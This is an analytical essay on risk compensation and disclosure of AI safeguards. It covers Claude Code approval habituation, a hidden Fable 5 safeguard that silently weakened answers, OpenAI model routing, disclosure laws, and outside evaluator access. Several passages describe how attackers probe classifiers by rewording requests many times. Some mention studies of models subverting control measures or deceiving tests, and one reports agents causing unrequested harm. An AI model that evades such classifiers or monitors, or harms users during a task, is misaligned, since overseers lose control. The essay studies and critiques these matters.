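A rough calculation shows why even a small response could matter. Suppose that, of 100 people with an illness that doctors should catch early, 60 would see a doctor promptly without any screening. At the 16 percent rate mentioned earlier, 16 of the 100 search for their symptoms before diagnosis. If the system recognises the illness in half of those 16, it alerts 8 people. If all 8 see a doctor promptly, the screening adds about 3 prompt visits, because 60 percent of them would have gone anyway.

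Suppose everyone hears about the screening and some of the 60 decide to wait for an alert. Most of those who wait never get one. If 6 percent wait, about 3 people see a doctor too late, and the benefit is gone. If 20 percent wait, the number of prompt visits falls from 60 to about 52, which is worse than no screening. All the numbers except the 16 percent are invented, but any safeguard that covers few people can do net harm if many of the others think it covers them.

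Secrecy would partly avoid this. A search engine could quietly show more results about diabetes to someone whose queries suggest they have it, or show them an advertisement offering help with diagnosis. The article considers both options and notes that they intrude somewhat on privacy and autonomy. A direct alert would reveal the screening to its recipient, who might then expect another alert next time.

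Formally disclosing a safeguard might leave most people as unaware of it as secrecy would. The article reports that among roughly 116 million search-engine users, only 0.05 percent opened the terms of use in a month. A company could describe its screening in those terms without changing many people's behaviour, but hardly anyone would have given informed consent. The article's remedy, telling users when the service can't screen them, is better targeted because it reaches people who would otherwise wait for an alert they won't get.

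### How much autonomy people give AI agents

An AI agent can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as produce text. Companies that deploy agents decide which actions an agent may take without a person's approval, and often leave some of that choice to their employees. The most detailed figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users at a time when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default.

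| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The typical turn took about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

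The first row alone would look like growing carelessness. The second suggests that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who trust the agent are probably more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions, the point at which automatic approval passed 40 percent. Nobody had announced a new safeguard to these users, so the increase can't be a response to an announcement. If it reflects growing trust, that trust came from experience, and hiding a safeguard would not prevent it.

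Giving a safer agent more autonomy offsets its safeguards only if more harm gets through as a result. People use agents to save work, so it makes sense to delegate more to a safer one. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits justified trust better than carelessness, although an agent can succeed at a task and still do damage elsewhere.

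In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with evidence that people were no longer reading the approval requests. Users approved 97 percent of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the checks.

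Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, without telling them what the study was measuring, and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. That decline looks like habituation, in which people stop noticing something they see too often. It is not risk compensation, because the testers had not gained any protection. They also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers who were.

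These results limit how much harm reduced care could do. If people kept reviewing every request in addition to the classifier, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. If people relied on the classifier completely, it would have caught 89.0 percent. Even a total loss of vigilance would make little difference with commands like these, because reviewers were not very vigilant to begin with. The drop in detection would be larger if they had been careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

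The other way to offset the classifier is to give the agent more work. Business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes for review than those who didn't. If auto mode caused all of that increase and dangerous commands rose in proportion, there would be 125 dangerous commands under auto mode for every 100 under manual approval. About 14 of the 125 would get through, compared with 11 without the extra work and 86 under manual approval. The extra work would therefore offset about 4 percent of the classifier's benefit. Under these assumptions, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the benefit disappeared.

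The assumptions may be too optimistic. People might use auto mode for riskier work as well as for more work, and one command that destroys a company's database matters more than many that do minor damage. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and the rate among flagged sessions doesn't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

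None of these figures isolates the effect of knowing about the classifier. If Anthropic had run it secretly behind the usual approval requests, people would have kept approving nearly everything and the classifier would have caught most of what they missed. That would have prevented any offset but kept the interruptions that auto mode exists to remove. The figures don't isolate the effect of a sandbox either. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. It could encourage people to supervise less, though for now this is only an analogy with the other evidence. Supervising less would be dangerous mainly if people carried the habit over to agents working outside the sandbox.

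### Whether a deployer can assess risk without knowing the safeguards

A deployer has a stronger reason than most users to find out how safe a model is, because the deployer may have to pay for harm the model causes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible.

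A deployer can test its finished product and count the failures without knowing what safeguards the developer has built into the model, but these tests don't show how much of the protection comes from the deployer's own safeguards. Suppose a company's product receives 10,000 dangerous requests a year. The company's filter blocks 90 percent of them, and so does a filter inside the model that the company doesn't know about.

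| | Both filters working | Developer removes its filter |
|---|---|---|
| **The filters miss different requests, independently** | 100 get through | 1,000 get through |
| **The filters miss the same requests** | 1,000 get through | 1,000 get through |

A company in the first row would find in testing that only 1 percent of dangerous requests get through, and would probably credit its own filter. If the developer then changed the model, the risk could rise tenfold even though the company had changed nothing. To plan for this, the company needs to know that the developer's filter exists, roughly what it achieves and when it changes. It doesn't need to know exactly how that filter works, which is the information most useful to an attacker.

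The same example contains the best argument for not telling deployers about a safeguard. In the first row, 1,000 requests a year get through before the developer adds its filter, and 100 get through afterwards. If the company finds out and drops its own filter to save money, the number returns to 1,000, a complete offset. Secrecy would prevent that, but the company's risk assessment would be wrong about where its safety comes from. A contract requiring the company to keep its own filter would also prevent the offset.

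No one knows whether deployers actually drop precautions in this way, and a developer would have trouble finding out. Anthropic estimates that 80 percent of the actions agents took through its API had at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way. But Anthropic can't see everything its customers have built around the model, including any human review that happens later. Neither the developer nor the deployer fully knows what precautions the other has taken, so each could neglect one because it assumes the other has taken it.

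### Regulators and voters

Announced safeguards could also weaken support for regulation. A legislator who hears that a company has strong protections may put off a bill, and voters may turn to other issues. The public would then bear the risk even if no user or deployer changed their behavior. Lighter rules may be justified if a model really is safer, but officials might overestimate a safeguard or relax rules that also cover companies without it.

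The experiment by Marreiros and colleagues offers indirect evidence. After reading the news extract, participants also voted on whether a donation should go to a digital rights foundation or to one unrelated to privacy. The vote was meant to test whether people who learn about a threat only protect themselves or also push for protection for everyone. Neither the good news nor the bad news changed the vote, although both made people more guarded with their own details. So reassuring news about two companies did not noticeably weaken support for a privacy cause. But voting on someone else's donation in a ten-minute survey is very different from supporting a law, and the news was about data protection, not AI.

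Beyond that, the case rests on analogy. The bank studies suggest that people adjust to official promises when they believe them, and the iPrEx trial suggests that they may not adjust much to a protection whose effectiveness is uncertain. Neither the bank studies nor the trial examined how people decide how strictly to regulate someone else.

Legislators' own measures might also reassure them. Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent bills would require chatbots to carry warning labels, and they worry that such labels offer "a false sense of protection". Their experiment gives some support for this worry, since the plain AI label had no detectable effect. They did not test whether legislators would demand less from developers after passing a labelling law.

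An experiment on voters would need one group to read about a danger and the safeguard against it, a second to read about the danger alone, and a third to read nothing. The second group is needed because any mention of a safeguard also reminds readers of the danger. In the privacy experiment, that reminder seems to have mattered more than whether the news was good. If support for regulation was lower in the first group than in the second, the difference would measure reassurance. Researchers could then tell participants how well the safeguard had performed in independent tests, and see whether support for regulation recovered when the results were poor.

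## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, it added safeguards that it left out of Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. Most of them were visible. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95 percent of sessions in early data had no fallbacks.

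The one hidden safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic altered either the request or the model's inner workings to make the answer less useful, and gave users no sign of this.

Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic estimates that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. But the launch announcement listed only the visible safeguards, an omission that *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) calls misleading.

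Anthropic therefore hid when the safeguard activated, but not that it existed. This resembles New Zealand's hidden speed cameras, except that a speeding driver there eventually got a ticket, whereas a Fable 5 user would never learn that the safeguard had activated.

AI researchers found the passage within hours, and many were furious. Late the next day, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but amended its *System Card* (2026) on June 11. The card now describes a fallback to Opus 4.8, with a notice, in the company's apps. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal and a reason by default.

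### Why Anthropic restricted these requests, and why it hid the restriction

Anthropic's main stated reason for the restriction was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier can also stop people who ignore the terms. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that the company wanted to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips.

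Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard were different. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target and flag very few harmless requests by mistake.

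An attacker who is notified whenever the safeguard triggers can reword the request and try again, and software can do this thousands of times. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether an answer is slightly worse than it should be, which is much harder to automate.

This also explains why a visible safeguard may need to flag more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how its cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who finds a small gap then usually gets through only requests in this "safety margin", not dangerous ones. If a hidden safeguard is harder to probe, it can work with a smaller margin.

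*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hiding a safeguard makes it more robust, Anthropic did not hide the ones against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more important. One possible answer is that Anthropic had put more work into those safeguards. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. This would fit its claim that visible safeguards take longer to build, although the company does not offer this explanation itself.

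People also disagreed about whether secrecy would fool the actors Anthropic was most worried about. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to study the answers for a few hours, learn to recognise the weakened ones and treat them as refusals. Another replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen the model's full ability in AI research. That reply seems right for a single difficult question, where nobody knows how good the answer should be, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that can send the same task many times or compare Fable 5 with rival models.

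Anthropic's two reasons for secrecy are about evasion and mistaken flags, not risk compensation. A developer who learns about the restriction, like a car thief who learns about a tracker, has a reason to get around it but no reason to feel safer.

### Weak answers and suspicion

A hidden safeguard that weakens answers can spoil research even if it rarely activates. Suppose a scientist compares Fable 5 with another model on 100 programming tasks and the safeguard weakens ten of the answers. The scientist will underestimate Fable 5 and have no way to correct the result.

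Visible safeguards also interfere with testing, but testers can see which tasks are affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent when testers counted refusals as failures. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent for tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 percent overall. If the diversions had been hidden, the testers would have known only the overall rate.

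The safeguard could also make people suspicious of answers it had never touched. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. How reasonable this is depends on how often the safeguard affects a particular user. Suppose that 5 percent of ordinary answers are weak anyway, and that every answer the safeguard affects is weak. If it affects a share *s* of someone's requests, the chance that a given weak answer was deliberate is

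*s* / (*s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*))

| Share of requests affected | Chance that a weak answer was deliberate |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 30% | 90% |

The first row uses Anthropic's estimate for all traffic. The last row shows what that estimate could mean for the organisations most affected. If 0.1 percent of organisations sent 0.1 percent of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected about 30 percent of their requests. These organisations may well send more traffic than average, which would make the share smaller.

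Most users therefore had little reason to worry and a few had strong reason to, but people near the boundary could not tell which group they were in. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says that hardly any of the author's friends in AI safety research could work out whether their projects would trigger the restriction, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5. Some of their work, such as studying how models process information internally, is close to ordinary model development.

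Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that Anthropic overlooked this problem when it tried to affect as few people as possible. He would prefer a visible fallback in 0.3 percent of cases to a hidden restriction in 0.03 percent that makes people anxious about 3 percent of their queries. The 0.3 and 3 percent figures are illustrative, but the comparison is fair. A user who sees a notice can switch to another model, while one who only suspects interference may waste hours checking good answers.

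### Commercial self-interest

Anthropic's critics also accused it of using safety to protect its business. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who thought the episode made it more plausible that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

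Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can legitimately refuse to help competitors, whether its motive is commercial, safety or both. He adds that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways users can't see, for example on sexual or violent topics. That training differs in degree, though, because it usually applies to everyone who asks, whereas the hidden safeguard gave selected requests worse answers while appearing to help. Mowshowitz still considered the hidden version unacceptable.

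A visible restriction hinders competitors too, so the complaint about self-interest is mostly an objection to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Secrecy matters here mainly because it makes the company's motives harder to check. If a safeguard notifies users whenever it activates, they can compare cases and see whether it blocks more than its stated purpose requires. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* warns that a hidden safeguard could gradually expand, and that users who noticed worse answers might blame a general decline in the model.

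### Whether false positives rose

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined its classifiers. False positives may have risen at first, but we can't tell from public evidence, because Anthropic does not seem to have published a false positive rate for the hidden version.

Complaints are a poor guide to how often the classifier erred, since nobody could report a hidden false positive. Visible false positives would have produced more complaints even if the classifier had made fewer mistakes. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good, and the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

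Several other changes make it hard to compare the weeks before and after. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. It came back with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless programming requests more often. A programmer who saw more fallbacks in July may therefore have triggered a different safeguard.

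The most ridiculed false positives seem to have come from the biology safeguard. A writer for Understanding AI triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?" Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier in August after consulting experts, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests.

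By September the restriction on developing language models was apparently among the more accurate ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* places it among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* makes the weaker claim that volumes are low. If a classifier flags 30 of every 100,000 requests and 15 of those flags are wrong, the volume of false positives is low even though half of the flags are mistaken. *Refusals and fallback* also acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the restriction.

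If the September figures are right, a visible version could be fairly precise within about three months. Anthropic announced a visible replacement less than two days after launch, so hiding the safeguard may not have saved the company much time. But the replacement may have been less precise than Anthropic would have wanted at launch. The amended system card says Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner.

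Anthropic has since tried to discourage probing in another way, by charging for some requests that its safeguards block before the model produces any output, including requests about developing language models. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents, so 100,000 attempts cost $400, which would hardly deter a large company or a government. The charge also means that people pay for some requests blocked by mistake, but unlike secrecy, it lets them see and report those mistakes.

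### OpenAI's model routing

OpenAI had similar trouble with ChatGPT. In early September 2025 it announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages, and many objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system switched models for individual messages. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, so users had to ask to find out whether the safeguard had activated.

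When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it again used routing, sending some requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's documentation mentioned this, but some programmers first learned of it when they found the older model's name in their logs. OpenAI later added a notice to its programming tool, and it let people doing legitimate security work apply for access.

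Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI had disclosed that a safeguard existed without clearly showing users when it activated. But OpenAI's users could notice the switch to a different model from signs such as a change of tone or name. Fable 5's hidden safeguard kept the same model and name. Critics discovered it by reading the system card, and it might have stayed secret much longer if Anthropic had left out that passage.

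### The costs of discovery

Disclosing the safeguard inconspicuously did almost nothing to keep it secret from AI researchers. Hardly anyone reads a search engine's terms of use, but experts read the system card for the most capable public model and look for this kind of detail. They also have large audiences, so a fact that very few people had read on Tuesday morning was international technology news by Wednesday.

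News coverage of the safeguard was not always accurate. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original restriction as a silent switch to a less capable model, although the system card had said that Fable 5 would not switch models. The inaccuracy matters because people who discover a safeguard respond to what they think it does. Some users suspected sabotage, which goes further than the reduced effectiveness Anthropic had described.

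The discovery of a hidden safeguard can also create distrust that is hard for a company to remove. Anthropic could notify users whenever the new safeguard activated, but it could not show them that no other hidden safeguard remained. Mowshowitz praised the quick reversal and considered the matter largely settled, yet he expected some people to keep doubting that Anthropic had stopped. An outside auditor with access to the company's systems could help if users trusted the auditor.

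It is harder to tell whether Anthropic lost customers over the episode. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. But this was in September, when the interventions were visible. Anthropic was then releasing Fable 5.1, which it said would cut interventions by 85 percent for medical and biology questions and by roughly 60 percent per session for some cybersecurity users. Visible safeguards evidently drive some people away too. The suspension in June would also obscure any sudden drop in use after the backlash.

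None of this measures how much risk compensation offset the safeguard's benefit, because Anthropic also changed the safeguard when making it visible, replacing weakened answers with answers from Opus 4.8. Some users also knew about the hidden version from the first day, and it restricted different people from those it was meant to protect.

ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations is a better case for studying risk compensation, because it is meant to protect the user. Someone who knows about it might rely on ChatGPT in a crisis instead of calling a friend, and a parent might supervise a teenager less closely. The complaints in September 2025 were about losing a preferred model, so they aren't evidence of whether this happens. Researchers could test for it by telling a random half of adult users about the routing and comparing how often each group sought help from other people.

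## Disclosure, accountability and the ethics of relying on ignorance

The argument for hiding a safeguard holds only if secrecy does more good than harm. One likely harm is that outsiders can't find faults in a safeguard they don't know about. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 accidents a year if nobody changed their behaviour, and people offset 10 percent of that benefit once they hear about it. The safeguard would then prevent 90 accidents a year if announced, and 100 if hidden and working as intended. But if there is a one in five chance of a fault that halves its effect, and outsiders who knew about the safeguard would have spotted the fault in time to fix it, the hidden safeguard would also prevent only 90 accidents a year on average.

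The numbers are invented, but when the offset is small, even a modest chance of an undetected fault can make secrecy the worse choice.

### What disclosure makes possible

Disclosure can push rivals to match a safeguard. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same promise. The programme OpenAI announced in November was more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed it but wrote that it did not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other researchers, who could make it only because the promise was public.

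People can contest a safeguard's mistakes only if they know it has acted, so Anthropic's reversal on Fable 5 mattered even though the restriction stayed in place.

Hiding safeguards can also make it harder to establish liability in court. Someone who sues over an injury usually has to show what the company did wrong and that this caused the harm. If a hidden safeguard failed, the injured person may not know to ask about it, and a court can order the company to hand over internal documents only after someone has sued. A deployer may likewise be unable to show whether its own filter failed or the developer's did.

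Some of these benefits don't require everyone to know about the safeguard. An inspector can test it in private, and a court can examine it after an accident. The offset depends mostly on what users and deployers believe, so a company could in principle disclose the safeguard to inspectors but not to its users. Laws already give authorities some information that the public doesn't get, though for other reasons.

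### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), these developers must write, implement and conspicuously publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

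Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must state the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, the statute requires them to describe the nature of the redaction and explain why they made it, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full version for five years.

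California keeps reports of serious incidents out of public view by exempting them from its public records law, but the state can share them with legislators, the governor and the federal government. Large developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, and less if people are in imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, bring the act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They also let the state's financial regulator write and enforce further rules, so some details could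 still change.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, give technical documentation to the authorities on request, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. This last duty should help deployers tell which protections come from the developer, although it doesn't clearly require the developer to list every safeguard.

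Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of these models. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out details whose release would weaken a protection.

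| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| **For the public** | Risk framework, report on each new model | Risk framework, report on each new model | Summary of training data, and in some cases summaries of risk documents |
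| **For authorities only** | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports, other filings | Technical documentation, full model reports, incident reports |
| **Grounds for withholding details from the public** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Similar to California's | Commercial secrets, details that would weaken a protection |

These laws would make it hard to hide a major safeguard completely, at least one that guards against a catastrophe. They have much less to do with everyday harms such as bad advice or lost privacy, where users are more likely to compensate. They also concern documents, so neither American law requires a company to tell a user when a safeguard activates.

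A company can comply without many people noticing what it disclosed. In both California and New York, a system card can serve as the transparency report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the New York report must be clear and conspicuous, but this applies to how the company publishes the document, not how easily readers can find a particular fact in it. A passage deep in a long system card, like the one about Fable 5's hidden safeguard, could apparently be enough to comply.

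SB 53 doesn't allow developers to redact information just because it might make people careless. A developer could try to argue that announcing a safeguard would endanger public safety by making people careless, but that would stretch the public safety exception, whose more obvious purpose is to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. A developer that hides a safeguard also can't freely deny having it, since the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

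The law also makes some secrets harder to keep. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and it bars developers from using contracts to silence them. This protects an employee who reports that a secret safeguard doesn't work, but probably not one who merely thinks the public should know about a safeguard that works.

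### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators can examine information that a company won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. In October 2026 it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require the evaluators to redact some sensitive findings.

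A company's right to redact an evaluation can matter as much as the evaluator's right to publish it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

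METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and whether they affected the findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

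Readers can learn from such a statement how much they are missing. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a similar statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers can reasonably check the first report's reasoning but have to take more of the second on trust. Without these statements, the two reports might have looked equally well supported.

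Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report in late November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off". Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), requesting a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee responsible for scrutiny.

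Byrne's distinction is sound, since Anthropic's stated fear is that rivals will learn the information. But every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each person who sees a document has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 6 percent with six readers and 18 percent with 20. Whether the extra 12 percentage points are worth accepting depends on what the committee could do with the evidence, and legislators, unlike METR, can change the law.

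Anthropic said it redacted details of its research to avoid helping competitors, so the redactions are little evidence of whether users would compensate for a safeguard. They are more relevant to racing between developers, where a rival's knowledge could speed up the whole field.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish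 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower in some ways. Transluce gets six weeks to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, and it warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused.

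Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. An evaluator can't, for example, ask for documents about a hidden safeguard that nobody has mentioned. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

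These arrangements are also voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. A company that can choose its evaluators and limit what they see can still learn a lot from them, but the public has less reason to rely on their findings.

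### Which arrangements would limit the offset

A company can also announce that a safeguard exists without revealing the details. This worked well against American car thieves, who knew that some cars had LoJack but not which ones. It seems less useful against risk compensation, as a small extension of the earlier model shows.

Suppose each person in a group has a risk of 100 without any safeguard. Half of them have a safeguard that cuts their risk by 20 percent, and everyone increases their exposure by half the reduction they expect.

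| What people know | Change in exposure | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 90 |
| Exactly who has the safeguard | 10% more among those who have it | 94 |
| That half of them have it, but not who | 5% more among everyone | 94.5 |

Uncertainty makes the outcome slightly worse than full disclosure, because people without the safeguard also take more risk. If a share *q* of people have a safeguard that reduces risk by *p*, and *k* is the strength of the response, the difference as a share of the original risk is

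*k* × *p*² × *q* × (1 − *q*)

This is never negative if people respond to the average protection they expect. The result could change if uncertainty itself made them cautious. But in this model, a policy that deters attackers by making them guess leaves most of the offset in place and shifts some of it to people who have no protection.

A company could instead publish the details but never promote them. Carmakers do something close to this with door beams. Most customers won't compensate because they won't read about the safeguard, while experts can still look for faults. Attackers will read the documents too, so this approach does little to prevent evasion. It also works only for safeguards that are too dull to attract news coverage.

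Private access for auditors can limit both problems, as long as the auditors keep the secret. They can look for faults without telling users that the safeguard exists, and examine whether the developer has become too confident in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could question the company's judgement because it had seen extensive private data. But it could not make Anthropic act differently, and developers are the people most able to offset a safeguard they know about.

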